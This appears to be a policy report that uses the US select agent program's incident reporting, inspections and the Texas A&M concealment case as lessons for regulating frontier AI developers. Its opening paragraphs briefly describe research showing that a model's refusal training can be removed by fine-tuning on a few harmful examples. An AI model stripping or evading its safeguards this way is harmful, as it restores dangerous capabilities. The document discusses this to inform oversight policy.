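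Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, which serves a purpose similar to inactivating a pathogen. This training can be easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of it from Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training them further on as few as ten harmful examples. A model that refuses every dangerous request at release may therefore still be dangerous, like Dugway's spores, which appeared dead when staff tested them.

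A more durable method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge even when trained further on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the results may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

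Inactivation rules suggest a test that a law could require before a model's release. A laboratory checks its inactivation method by trying to grow the organism afterwards, and a developer could likewise try to restore dangerous abilities by retraining the model. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to send the government the results and report how much data and computation it had used. Those amounts matter because a short test can miss a danger that a longer one would find, as happened at the CDC in 2014. Even without a power to block the release, the government would have time to prepare defences or warn the developer while it could still change its mind.

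## How laboratories report theft, loss and release

The select agent program requires laboratories to report three kinds of incident to the government. A theft is the unauthorized taking of a select agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release is either an occupational exposure, meaning that someone at work may have had contact with the agent, or an escape beyond the primary barriers, such as the ventilated cabinet where scientists open cultures. Nearly all reports concern releases, and most of those come from hospitals and other laboratories that never planned to handle a select agent.

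### From the needlestick to the form

Suppose a researcher at the state university in the earlier example is injecting a mouse with plague bacteria. The mouse jerks, and the needle goes through her gloves into her thumb. Under the sample procedures in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan*, the university first gets her medical care, then contains the bacteria, then notifies the program. She washes the wound and leaves for the clinic while a colleague secures the mouse and the syringe. Plague is a Tier 1 agent, so the university must already have enrolled her in an occupational health program, whose doctors should know which antibiotics to give.

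The order of the response depends on the danger. If bacteria had escaped from the laboratory room, staff would first contain them, evacuate the area and decontaminate it. If the researcher had already fallen ill, the university would call local public health officials before calling the program.

The university must notify the CDC or APHIS immediately. The regulation, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, doesn't set a number of hours, but it lists what the notice must contain:

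- the agent and, if known, the strain;
- an estimate of the quantity released;
- when the release happened and how long it lasted;
- the building and room;
- where the agent went, such as inside the building, outdoors or into the waste system;
- how many people at the institution it may have reached;
- what staff have done in response;
- any hazard the release poses.

The researcher's supervisor could answer nearly all of this within an hour, and none of it requires the university to know why the accident happened.

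Within seven calendar days of discovering the release, the university must also submit APHIS/CDC Form 3. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the Responsible Official can open the original notice in the program's online system, add the missing details and submit it as the full form. Instructions that APHIS/CDC issued in 2004 have the same two steps, so laboratories have worked to this timetable for more than 20 years.

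The Federal Select Agent Program's form, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, consists mostly of boxes to tick. The university enters the dates of the accident and of its first notice, so officials can see any delay. It rates the severity from negligible to high and marks the type of release, such as a needlestick, an animal bite, a spill or an equipment failure. The release types now include failed inactivation, which the GAO found missing from the form in 2016.

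The university must then state what protective equipment the researcher wore, how far the bacteria spread and how many people, animals or plants they reached. It describes any internal investigation, the root causes identified and the remedies begun, such as retraining or new equipment. It also attaches a timeline of events without names or other personal details. The Responsible Official signs the form, and a knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or prison.

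The program estimates that the form takes an hour on average, including the time to gather the information. At that rate, laboratories spent about 282 hours on the 282 reports they filed in 2024. The estimate excludes treatment and investigation, and it may be low. According to Learn Laws, the CDC raised its estimates for all of the program's paperwork this September, partly to correct earlier underestimates.

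### What counts as an exposure

The regulation defines occupational exposure as any "reasonably anticipated" contact with the agent that may result from a person's duties, whether through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes, a needle or breathing. The needlestick therefore counts as soon as it happens, and the university must report it without waiting to see whether the researcher develops symptoms or tests positive.

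An escape beyond the primary barriers counts as a release even if nobody was nearby. The Federal Select Agent Program gives the example of a spill outside a safety cabinet. The Agriculture Department's matching rule for plant pathogens, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers only escapes beyond the primary barriers, presumably because these pathogens rarely threaten the people who handle them.

Officials review each report to judge how likely an exposure was. A needle that pierces the skin is easy to judge. A small spill that a fully protected scientist cleans up at once is harder, and the judgment may depend on whether she wore a respirator and whether the liquid splashed. In 2024, officials agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the 273 reported releases posed minimal or no risk of exposure, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. They classed the other 231 as exposures, although in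 seven the laboratory decided that nobody needed medical follow-up.

Follow-up ranges from watching for a fever, through physical examinations and blood tests, to a course of antibiotics. The researcher with the needlestick would probably take antibiotics for about a week and check her temperature. Symptoms of plague usually appear within about a week, so she would know the outcome around the time the form was due.

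Other infections, such as brucellosis, can take months to appear, so a laboratory reporting on day seven may have to tick "not currently known" when asked whether anyone became infected. The regulation doesn't require another report once the answer is known. Officials evidently find out, because they publish the number of illnesses each year, but a short closing report after the incubation period would be more dependable.

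### When the FBI gets involved

A theft or loss involves the FBI, though a needlestick normally does not. The laboratory must immediately contact law enforcement as well as the program, even if it has already recovered the material or identified the thief. The program's sample procedures have the laboratory contact local authorities first, then the program, then the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. On Form 3, the laboratory names the officers it spoke to. For a loss, it also gives the date of its last inventory and how long the material was missing. For a theft, it says whether the thief forced a way in, lacked authorization or had help from an insider.

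The program also reports every theft or loss to the FBI, along with other security problems. Besides the nine losses and the former employee mentioned earlier, its 14 notifications in 2024 covered two discoveries of agents that were outside registered rooms or not listed in the inventory, a trespasser who never reached a registered room, and a suspected phishing email.

Laboratories reported no thefts that year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* describes the eight losses blamed on record-keeping as "not the actual loss of material". This is probably right but hard to prove. If a vial is missing and a scientist remembers destroying it without updating the inventory, investigators can only reconstruct what happened, and a dishonest scientist could give the same explanation. A thief who took only a drop from a vial would leave no missing vial to report.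 The absence of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything. The release figures are more informative because someone who has just had a needlestick has a strong reason to seek help.

### Laboratories that meet an agent by accident

The duty to report also applies to laboratories that have never registered. Suppose a hospital's laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample. The technicians have no reason to suspect a select agent, so they handle the plates on an open bench. Days later, a reference laboratory identifies the bacteria as *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia and is a Tier 1 agent. The reference laboratory must tell both the hospital and the government. The hospital discovers only then that its staff may have breathed in the bacteria, and its reporting deadline runs from that discovery.

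Under the regulation in the eCFR, a hospital keeps its exemption from registering only if it reports any theft, loss or release. It files the same form as a university, but a laboratory supervisor signs it instead of a Responsible Official, according to the instructions in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*.

After a release, the hospital has a harder job than the university, which knows which researcher had the needlestick and what was in the syringe. The hospital must work out who opened the plates over several days, who stood nearby and whether any of them is pregnant or has a weakened immune system, and it may end up offering antibiotics to half the staff on a shift.

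### The releases of 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program figures for 2024 show how much of the reporting comes from these accidental encounters.

| | Registered entities | Unregistered laboratories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 | 273 |
| Minimal or no risk of exposure | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Occupational exposure | 41 | 190 | 231 |
| People who received health services | 69 | 876 | 945 |
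| People per release with exposure | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The annual report gives only totals for the second and third rows, so the split between the two groups is an inference. It counts 41 registered and 190 unregistered entities that provided health services, which add up to 231, the total number of exposures. Subtracting 41 from the 83 releases at registered entities leaves exactly 42. The report also states that only 224 releases led to health services, which is a small discrepancy.

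If the split is right, half of the releases at registered entities exposed nobody to any real risk, while every release at an unregistered laboratory involved an exposure. This makes sense because a registered laboratory must report an escape from a safety cabinet even when everyone in the room wore a respirator, whereas a hospital usually files a report because its staff have already handled the agent without the right protection.

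Unregistered laboratories accounted for 70 percent of the release reports and 93 percent of the people followed up. None of the 945 people fell ill, and no agent spread to other workers or the surrounding community. Some of the 945 only watched for symptoms, but others took antibiotics, and some of those might have become ill without them, so the absence of illness doesn't mean that the exposures were harmless.

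For registered entities, the figures also give a rough accident rate:

83 releases / 230 entities ≈ 0.36 releases per entity per year

An average entity would therefore report a release about once every three years, and a release with an exposure about once every five or six. The 69 people who received health services equal 0.8 percent of the 8,902 people approved for access. These averages combine different kinds of workplaces. A laboratory that infects animals every day has many more chances of an accident than one that mainly stores frozen samples.

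No comparable rate exists for unregistered laboratories because nobody knows how many of them handle a select agent without ever identifying it. Known encounters give some idea. In 2024, laboratories of all kinds reported identifying select agents in samples 1,484 times, and roughly 360 of those reports came from unregistered laboratories. The 190 releases, which were reports of staff exposure at unregistered laboratories, equal 13 percent of all identifications, or about half of those by unregistered laboratories. The true rate probably lies between these two percentages, because registered reference laboratories often identify the agent after a hospital has already handled the sample.

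### Whether accidents have become more common

Laboratories file far more reports than they did when the program began. From February 2003 to December 2006, the program received 83 reports of theft, loss or release. In the most detailed study of the early years, *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (2012), CDC officials Richard Henkel, Thomas Miller and Robbin Weyant analysed 727 reports that the CDC received from 2004 through 2010.

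| Period | All reports | Average per year | Losses reported | Releases reported | Infections acquired in laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to December 2006 | 83 | 21 | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| 2004 to 2010 | 727 | 104 | 88 | 639 | 11 |
| 2024 | 282 | 282 | 9 | 273 | 0 |

Henkel, Miller and Weyant found no confirmed thefts and only one confirmed loss, of a package in transit. None of the 11 infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. Annual reports rose steeply over the period they studied, from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, which the average for the period does not show. The 2024 total was only about 5 percent higher than the 2010 figure, but the comparison is rough because the earlier study left out reports sent to APHIS.

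A count of reports depends on two things that outsiders cannot observe separately:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that laboratories report

The 17-fold rise in reports from 2004 to 2010 could equally mean that laboratories had 17 times as many incidents or that the number of incidents stayed the same while the share reported rose from 5 to 85 percent.

Some of the increase was probably real. Congress spent heavily on research into dangerous pathogens after the 2001 anthrax letters, and more experiments mean more chances for needlesticks. But this work is unlikely to have grown 17-fold in six years. The two-step timetable did not change, so a new deadline can't explain the rise. A better explanation is that laboratories became more willing to report and more aware that they had to, especially after the CDC found in 2007 that Texas A&M University had failed to report an infection.

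Infections offer a partial check, because an ill employee is harder to overlook than a torn glove. From 2004 through 2010, 11 infections followed 639 reported releases, or 1.7 percent. If each release in 2024 had carried the same risk, about 4.7 infections would have followed, and the chance of seeing none would have been:

(1 − 11/639)^273 ≈ 0.009, or about 1 percent

If infections had instead continued at the earlier yearly average of 1.6, however many reports laboratories filed, a year without any would be unremarkable:

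e^(−11/7) ≈ 0.21, or about 21 percent

The typical report in 2024 therefore seems to have described a less dangerous event than the typical report in the earlier period. Laboratories may be reporting more of their minor incidents, or protective equipment and prompt antibiotics may have made exposures safer. One year is a small sample, and the mix of hospitals and research laboratories may have changed, so the calculation can't distinguish between these explanations. It is still evidence against the idea that reports rose because laboratories were having many more serious accidents.

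The number of registered entities has also mostly fallen since 2015, so growth in the program cannot explain the high total in 2024. Unregistered laboratories filed 190 reports, a number that depends on how many patients come in with these diseases and how many hospitals know the rules.

Three species of *Brucella* were removed from the select agent list in January 2025, so comparisons with later years will need an adjustment. These species accounted for 229 of the 817 identifications in human samples that the CDC received in 2024, or 28 percent. *Brucella* is a common hazard for hospital technicians because it spreads easily through the air when they handle cultures on an open bench. Laboratories no longer have to report those exposures to the program, so the number of reported releases should fall even if hospitals become no safer.

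### The case for a low bar and wide coverage

If the program had required reports only when someone fell ill, it would have received none about releases in 2024 and 11 in the seven years that Henkel and his colleagues studied. With so few cases, officials could not have learned much about which gloves fail or which procedures cause needlesticks. The low threshold for reporting gives them hundreds of smaller accidents to compare.

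A low bar for reporting produces 282 reports a year, or about one per working day, and 42 releases with little or no risk are a tolerable number of false alarms. Officials can also use the severity rating on Form 3 to decide which reports to read first. This eases the common and reasonable worry that trivial reports will distract officials from serious ones. A low bar also makes reporting a normal part of running a laboratory, since the average registered entity files a report every three years. Managers then have less reason to fear that a report will make them look careless, though this benefit is harder to measure.

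Splitting the report in two lets officials hear about an escaped pathogen early, rather than perhaps a week later, and gives laboratories time to investigate the cause. There is little evidence, however, that faster reporting has prevented harm. A researcher pricked by a needle gets antibiotics from her university's clinic whether or not anyone has called the CDC. An early call matters more when other people need a warning, for instance because several hospitals handled the same patient's samples. The program collects the date of each first notice but does not publish the delays in its annual report, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly laboratories call.

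A duty limited to registered entities would have missed 190 releases and 876 of the 945 people who received health services in 2024, which is the strongest argument for also covering people who encounter the hazard by accident. The government could not have found the unregistered laboratories in advance through registration, because they did not know they would need to register. An equivalent AI rule would bind a hosting company that found stolen model weights on its servers, as well as the developer that lost them.

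The reporting duty works only if the people it covers know about it. A registered university has a Responsible Official whose job includes calling the program. A small hospital may identify a select agent only once in ten years, and its supervisor may never have heard of Form 3. The identification process partly makes up for this, because the reference laboratory has to contact both the hospital and the government. Officials then know that the hospital handled the agent and can ask whether its staff were at risk.

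## How inspectors check laboratories and what they missed

The incident figures include only what laboratories choose or remember to report. The program sends inspectors to check whether laboratories follow the rules, and they may enter any registered laboratory without notice. Inspectors can easily compare a laboratory with its paperwork, but finding something the paperwork leaves out is much harder. At Texas A&M University, the CDC learned of an infected worker only after an outside group asked for the university's records.

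### What inspectors do

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The table lists each by its main purpose, though some had more than one.

| Type of inspection | Purpose | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check the parts of a registration most likely to have problems, often including earlier violations | 141 |
| Renewal | Review the whole facility before renewing its certificate | 24 |
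| Amendment assessment | Check a proposed change, such as a new laboratory room | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Review a laboratory at biosafety level 4 | 9 |
| New entity | Check an applicant before it gets a certificate | 5 |
| Compliance | Concentrate on compliance problems | 2 |

One or two inspectors may be able to check a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the program. The inspectors work from checklists. They read the safety and security plans, check inventory and training records, walk through the rooms and interview staff.

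At the time of the audit, the program's policy was to make at least one verification visit to every laboratory between its three-yearly renewals, and it aimed to inspect level 4 laboratories every year. In February 2017 it decided to make all verification visits unannounced. If that policy still held in 2024, about 72 percent of inspections that year were unannounced, though the annual report doesn't separate them from announced ones. An unannounced visit gives staff no time to correct freezer records or postpone a risky experiment. Before a scheduled visit, a laboratory can use the program's online system to preview the items inspectors will assess.

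### What follows a finding

After a visit, the inspectors decide which of their observations were violations and how serious each one was. They may consult program leaders and lawyers to interpret the regulations consistently. The program aims to send the final report within 30 business days. If inspectors find an immediate threat to safety or security, they tell the laboratory at once, and the program follows up with a formal notice within 10 business days. It sent two such notices in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

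A laboratory with serious or repeated problems can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which sets target dates and lets officials monitor progress. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration when a violation endangers people, animals or plants, and can revoke it in the worst cases. It can also notify the FBI of a possible crime or refer a laboratory to federal investigators, who can impose fines.

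The program used few of these powers in 2024. One laboratory started a corrective action plan, and the only referral for possible fines was the inventory case mentioned earlier. It suspended and revoked no registrations. That was a fairly ordinary result, since GAO counted only 10 suspensions and revocations from 2003 through 2016, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of a year with none would be:

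e^(−10/14) ≈ 0.49, or about 49 percent

The annual report cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may well be true, but the report doesn't give the number or severity of violations that inspectors found in ordinary visits. Outsiders can see only the cases that led to formal action, so they can't tell whether there are few because laboratories are well run or because the regulator is lenient.

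The program publishes how quickly it sends its reports. In 2025 it issued 164 final reports in an average of 19 business days, and 88 percent met the 30-day target. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were late because a lapse in federal funding limited the program's work for 43 days in October and November. The program had met the target every time in the previous three years.

The lapse also seems to have reduced the number of inspections. The 164 reports include seven on inspections from 2024 and leave out 12 from December 2025, which implies about 169 inspections in 2025, 14 percent fewer than the year before. The lapse covered 12 percent of the year. An AI regulator that depended on annual appropriations would have the same weakness, and developers might keep training models while its staff were at home.

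### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M helped operate a chamber that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist for an experiment. She was an experienced scientist with a doctorate, but she normally worked with tuberculosis. She was not approved to work with *Brucella* and had no training in its particular hazards, so colleagues escorted her. The CDC later concluded that her access was unauthorized even with an escort.

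She cleaned the chamber afterwards wearing a respirator and loose-fitting protective glasses. This was adequate for tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing in the bacteria, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes. The investigation concluded that she was infected this way, according to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to a House subcommittee.

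Nobody noticed the exposure at the time. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor first thought she had flu. When the symptoms persisted, a specialist found an unidentified microorganism in her blood, and she remembered the experiment. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16, about nine weeks after the exposure. The delay made her illness worse, and the CDC thought the infection might have reached her nervous system or heart if she had not connected her illness to the experiment.

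The university should then have told the CDC immediately, but it did not. In November 2006, GAO staff studying the growth of high-containment laboratories visited the campus and asked a meeting of university officials whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent. Everyone in a key role who knew about the incidents was at the meeting, and nobody disclosed them.

The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, learned more than the inspectors had by filing public records requests. The records showed that a Texas A&M worker had been exposed to *Brucella*, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The university notified the CDC in April 2007, a year after the diagnosis.

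The CDC sent inspectors, who found from clinical records that several workers had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, another select agent, which causes Q fever. The university had not reported those results either. According to the CDC, it had also failed to report missing vials, missing animals and certain types of experiment.

On June 30, 2007, the CDC ordered Texas A&M University to stop all work with select agents. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension (CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). The CDC published its findings about two months later and kept the suspension in place until the university corrected the problems (CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*).

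In February 2008 the university announced that the Department of Health and Human Services had accepted its offer to pay $1 million. *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (CIDRAP News, 2008) quotes Elsa Murano, the university's new president, as saying she had proposed so much so that research could resume sooner. The department's inspector general dates the settlement to August 16, 2008, in a public record of penalties. The allegations included allowing the airborne experiments without the necessary approval. According to the record, every party to such settlements had denied liability, so the case never produced a formal judgment.

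### Why the rules did not bring it to light

Texas A&M was registered, and the CDC made a routine inspection there in early 2006. GAO's testimony dates the visit to February 22, 13 days after the exposure, in one passage and to April in another. If the inspectors came in February, they could not have discovered the infection, because the researcher herself did not yet know about it. But they also missed the unapproved experiment, which had already taken place by either date.

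Registration didn't help because it relied on the university to list its own people and experiments, and the university had listed neither the researcher nor the airborne work for *Brucella*. An inspector could have checked every approved experiment and found them all in order. To discover the unapproved one, the inspector would have needed to start from other evidence, such as the use of the chamber or the names of escorted visitors, and ask what those people had been doing.

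The reporting duty failed for different reasons before and after the diagnosis. Until April 16, the university did not know it had anything to report. After that, it had a strong incentive to keep quiet, because a report could bring bad publicity, questions from funders and a halt to research. GAO found little research on how much these fears deter laboratories from reporting. It also noted a common belief that infected workers are almost always to blame, which gives workers a reason to keep quiet too.

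The university also had weak internal oversight. Its biosafety officer told GAO that he was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training and had taken on the job when his predecessor retired. He was also an alternate Responsible Official but did not know what that role involved. He gave GAO a report on the *Brucella* infection that was dated June 2006 but discussed events from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy. If the government had relied only on the university's documents, its account of even the incident it knew about would have been unreliable.

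The Q fever results were harder to interpret, because about half of people infected with *Coxiella burnetii* never become ill and raised antibodies can date from years earlier. One of the workers had previously worked in a Chinese laboratory that had the bacterium. The university first reported raised antibodies and then stopped, arguing that an exposure should count only when symptoms appeared. CDC officials believed that the exposures had happened at Texas A&M and thought it unwise to wait for symptoms, since the delay could endanger the worker or, with a contagious disease, other people. They agreed that the definition of an exposure needed to be clearer. The university was reasonably unsure whether to report raised antibodies, but that did not excuse its failure to report a confirmed case of brucellosis.

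The Sunshine Project succeeded because Texas A&M is a public university, subject to public records requests. It could not have used the same method against a private company, and a federal statute limits which of its own records the program can be required to release. The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential reporting systems for anyone with concerns about a laboratory, but these have received at most five reports a year since 2015. AI companies are private, so their employees are the nearest substitute for a records request. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and that protection may do more to expose a concealed incident than another reporting form would.

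Inspectors can also approve a poorly protected laboratory if the rules don't require better security. In 2008, GAO assessed security around the country's five maximum-containment laboratories and found that two had few of the controls it looked for. The CDC had approved both. The other three had stronger security because the agencies that owned or controlled them required it, not because the select agent regulations did.

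### The 2017 audit

Nine years later, GAO examined the program itself and found shortcomings in its independence, choice of what to inspect, staffing, openness and enforcement. Independence is in question because the CDC and APHIS run laboratories that handle select agents and also employ the program's inspectors.

The agencies had tried to avoid inspecting their own laboratories by inspecting each other's. A 2012 agreement gave APHIS the lead in inspecting the CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment gave the CDC the lead at laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories after the amendment, including one of a laboratory that APHIS itself owned. Officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also continued to take part in inspections of CDC laboratories, because APHIS lacked their expertise in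 human diseases.

Whether this closeness led to leniency is harder to establish. Only one of the 10 laboratories that lost their registration or had it suspended from 2003 through 2016 was federal. That is about what equal treatment would produce, since federal bodies made up 13 percent of registered entities in 2024 and their share has been stable since 2015. Better evidence of leniency is that the program referred several laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer the health department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. No federal laboratory had ever been fined, partly because the inspector general saw no point in moving money from one part of the government to another.

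Program officials defended keeping the program within CDC and APHIS. Inspectors could consult the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and the CDC's emergency office helped them respond quickly when live anthrax from Dugway was discovered. These benefits are real, but a separate agency could arrange to borrow experts. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety regulator oversees laboratories that work with pathogens.

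GAO's second concern was that inspectors might be spending their time on the wrong things. Scientists complained about visits in which inspectors counted vials and checked that "Rob" in one record was the same person as "Robert" in another. Several experts thought the program should focus more on accidents, because laboratories had reported many accidents and no thefts. APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program for security, and that an inspector can easily check a lock but not whether scientists work safely when nobody is watching. Their second point illustrates a general problem, which is that inspectors tend to focus on what is easy to verify.

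Staff shortages and frequent travel delayed inspection reports. In August 2017 the program had 62 inspector positions for 276 registered entities, and seven of the CDC's 51 positions were vacant. APHIS inspectors generally spent 50 to 75 percent of their time travelling. The CDC missed its target for 27 percent of reports in 2016, and the slowest took 224 business days. One laboratory lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

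Both departments agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since marked every one as implemented. The changes included:

- a joint procedure, from December 2017, under which officials check before and after each inspection that neither agency has led a visit to its own laboratories;
- an outside review of the program's independence, finished in March 2019, with eight further recommendations;
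- joint training courses for new and experienced inspectors;
- two risk scores for each laboratory, one based on its size and agents and the other on its past violations, which officials use to schedule inspections.

Reporting times have improved a lot, and the improvement is easy to measure. The conflict of interest has shrunk but not disappeared, because the CDC and APHIS still run the program.

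Risk scores based on past violations reflect only the violations somebody found, so a laboratory that hides its accidents can look safer than an honest one, as the Texas A&M case shows. In 2017 the health department's inspector general suggested also considering whether a laboratory had reported losses or releases. That would add useful information, but laboratories might report less if every report made an inspection more likely. A fairer approach would count only serious incidents and late reports against a laboratory, and give it credit for prompt reports.

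### The laboratory in Reedley

These checks apply only to laboratories that the program knows about. In late 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse wall and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. A search in 2023 turned up thousands of vials of biological material, including potential pathogens such as HIV, tuberculosis and Ebola, according to ABC30's *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home*.

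Of those three, only Ebola virus is a select agent, and a list of suspected contents doesn't prove it was there. If it was, the operator was breaking the law by holding it without a certificate. If it wasn't, he may have needed no federal permission to hold the rest, since the Congressional Research Service found that federal biosafety policy generally doesn't cover privately funded work. An inspector would have had no reason to visit in either case.

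Police searched a house in Las Vegas in early 2026 and linked it to the same man, Jia Bei Zhu. Think Global Health reported that the garage held more than 1,200 samples, most of them too degraded to identify after storage at room temperature. Zhu had been in custody since 2023, and his lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that he was not involved in any laboratory at the house. In May a federal jury convicted him of all 12 counts of fraud over the Reedley business's sale of test kits (Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026)). Prosecutors relied on fraud law in a case that had alarmed people because of the pathogens, as they had with Larry Wayne Harris's plague order in 1995.

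Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, called for better oversight of biological research. More inspections of registered laboratories would not have found either illegal lab. Officials would have needed information from sources other than the operators, such as sales records from equipment suppliers or tips from landlords.

An AI regulator would have an advantage here, at least for large training runs, because the chip maker, the cloud provider and the power company would all know about a run on 25,000 chips. Officials could have compared the reports on large computing clusters under Executive Order 14110 with the developers' own notices. Such records would not help with stolen weights, because each copy of the model in the earlier example ran on only 16 chips, which a thief could keep in a garage.

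### How governments would check AI notices

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private firms. The July version requires a yearly audit of large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer would then publish a redacted report, which the Commerce Department, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would also receive. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for annual audits. These audits resemble a routine laboratory inspection and could fail in the same way if the auditor examines only the models and incidents the developer has disclosed.

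A very large developer must also hire a licensed outside body, called an *independent verification organization*. It would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and it could demand unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. This oversight goes further than select agent inspections, since program officials told GAO that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures.

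The developer would choose and pay the organization that judges it, and could replace a strict organization with a more lenient one. The bill prohibits material misrepresentations and requires GAO to report every year on whether the organizations are independent of the industry, but those measures would probably reveal a problem only after it had developed. The CDC and APHIS reduced their own conflict of interest by inspecting each other's laboratories. Congress could similarly have the Commerce Department assign an organization to each developer and collect the fee.

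The verifier should also look for incidents that the AI developer did not report. At Texas A&M, inspectors found the Q fever results by reading clinical records that the university kept for another purpose. The verifier could similarly read security alerts, engineers' messages and internal accounts of failures to check whether the developer reported each serious event.

Random checks would not be enough. Suppose a developer's staff record 2,000 problems in a year and the company wrongly leaves four of them unreported. If the verifier reads 200 records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is:

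1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34, or about 34 percent

Reading 1,000 records would raise the chance to about 94 percent. The verifier could read fewer records by taking every one that staff had marked as serious and a random sample of the rest. Even this method would miss problems that nobody wrote down, so the verifier should also interview staff without their managers present.

The European Commission has had stronger legal powers since August 2026, when it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine developers that refuse. But the Act doesn't set an inspection schedule. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient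 or when investigating systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It might therefore never inspect a developer that gives no cause for suspicion, whereas inspectors visit every registered laboratory at least every few years.

Governments also need staff who can test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Testing can show that a model helps users plan a cyberattack, but not that someone copied its weights or that the developer omitted a training run from its notification. To detect those problems, governments need staff who can examine records and computer systems.

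The number of people required need not be large. Suppose ten inspectors spent two weeks a year at each of 15 developers, the most that the Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover. That is 300 inspector-weeks. If each inspector spent 40 percent of a 48-week year on site, which is the CDC's limit on inspectors' travel, the government would need:

300 / (0.4 × 48) ≈ 16 inspectors

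An AI notification program would also need people to write the reports, follow up on violations and respond to emergencies. Recruiting them would be harder than funding the positions, because the companies they inspected could pay much more. GAO found that the select agent program struggled to keep inspectors because of the workload and travel, even though few laboratories compete for staff as much as AI companies do.

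## What the program has achieved and what it has cost

In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program says that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers, caused no reported illness or death among the public, and caused no outbreaks among animals or plants. This is a good record, but the claim is narrower than it sounds, and a much weaker program could perhaps have made it too.

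### The safety record

The claim about workers covers only deaths, so it leaves out everyone who fell ill and recovered. CDC officials counted 11 laboratory infections from 2004 through 2010 alone. The claim also leaves out hospitals and other unregistered laboratories, which filed most of the release reports in 2024. It doesn't count near misses either. Dugway shipped live anthrax for about a decade, but those years are part of the clean record because no one fell ill.

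Two deaths fall outside the claim because the program did not cover the bacteria involved. In September 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium that the program had excluded from its rules. Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that makes iron build up in the body, which probably compensated for the strain's difficulty in taking up iron. In April 2012 Richard Din, a young researcher at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, died after being infected with the meningitis bacterium he was studying, which is not on the program's list.

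The claim about animals is open to dispute because it depends on not counting a few infected monkeys at a research center as an outbreak. In late 2014, monkeys in an outdoor breeding colony at the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana caught melioidosis, a disease caused by a Tier 1 agent. The bacteria matched a strain the center's laboratory was studying, and investigators thought workers had probably carried it outside on their clothing.

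Even a flawless record would say little about the worst accidents, because they were always rare. Suppose that accidents of a certain kind happen at random across the whole program. The chance of seeing none in the 22 years from 2003 through 2024 is:

e^(−22 / average years between accidents)

| Average time between accidents | Chance of none in 22 years |
|---|---|
| 7 years | 4 percent |
| 25 years | 41 percent |
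| 100 years | 80 percent |
| 200 years | 90 percent |

The record is therefore fairly good evidence that regulated laboratories don't kill a worker every seven years. It provides almost no evidence about the risk of a disaster that might happen once a century, such as an escaped virus that starts an epidemic. Halving that risk would have raised the chance of a clean record only from 80 to 90 percent. With 230 sites, one disaster a century means one for every 23,000 years of laboratory operation, and the program has accumulated fewer than 10,000 such years.

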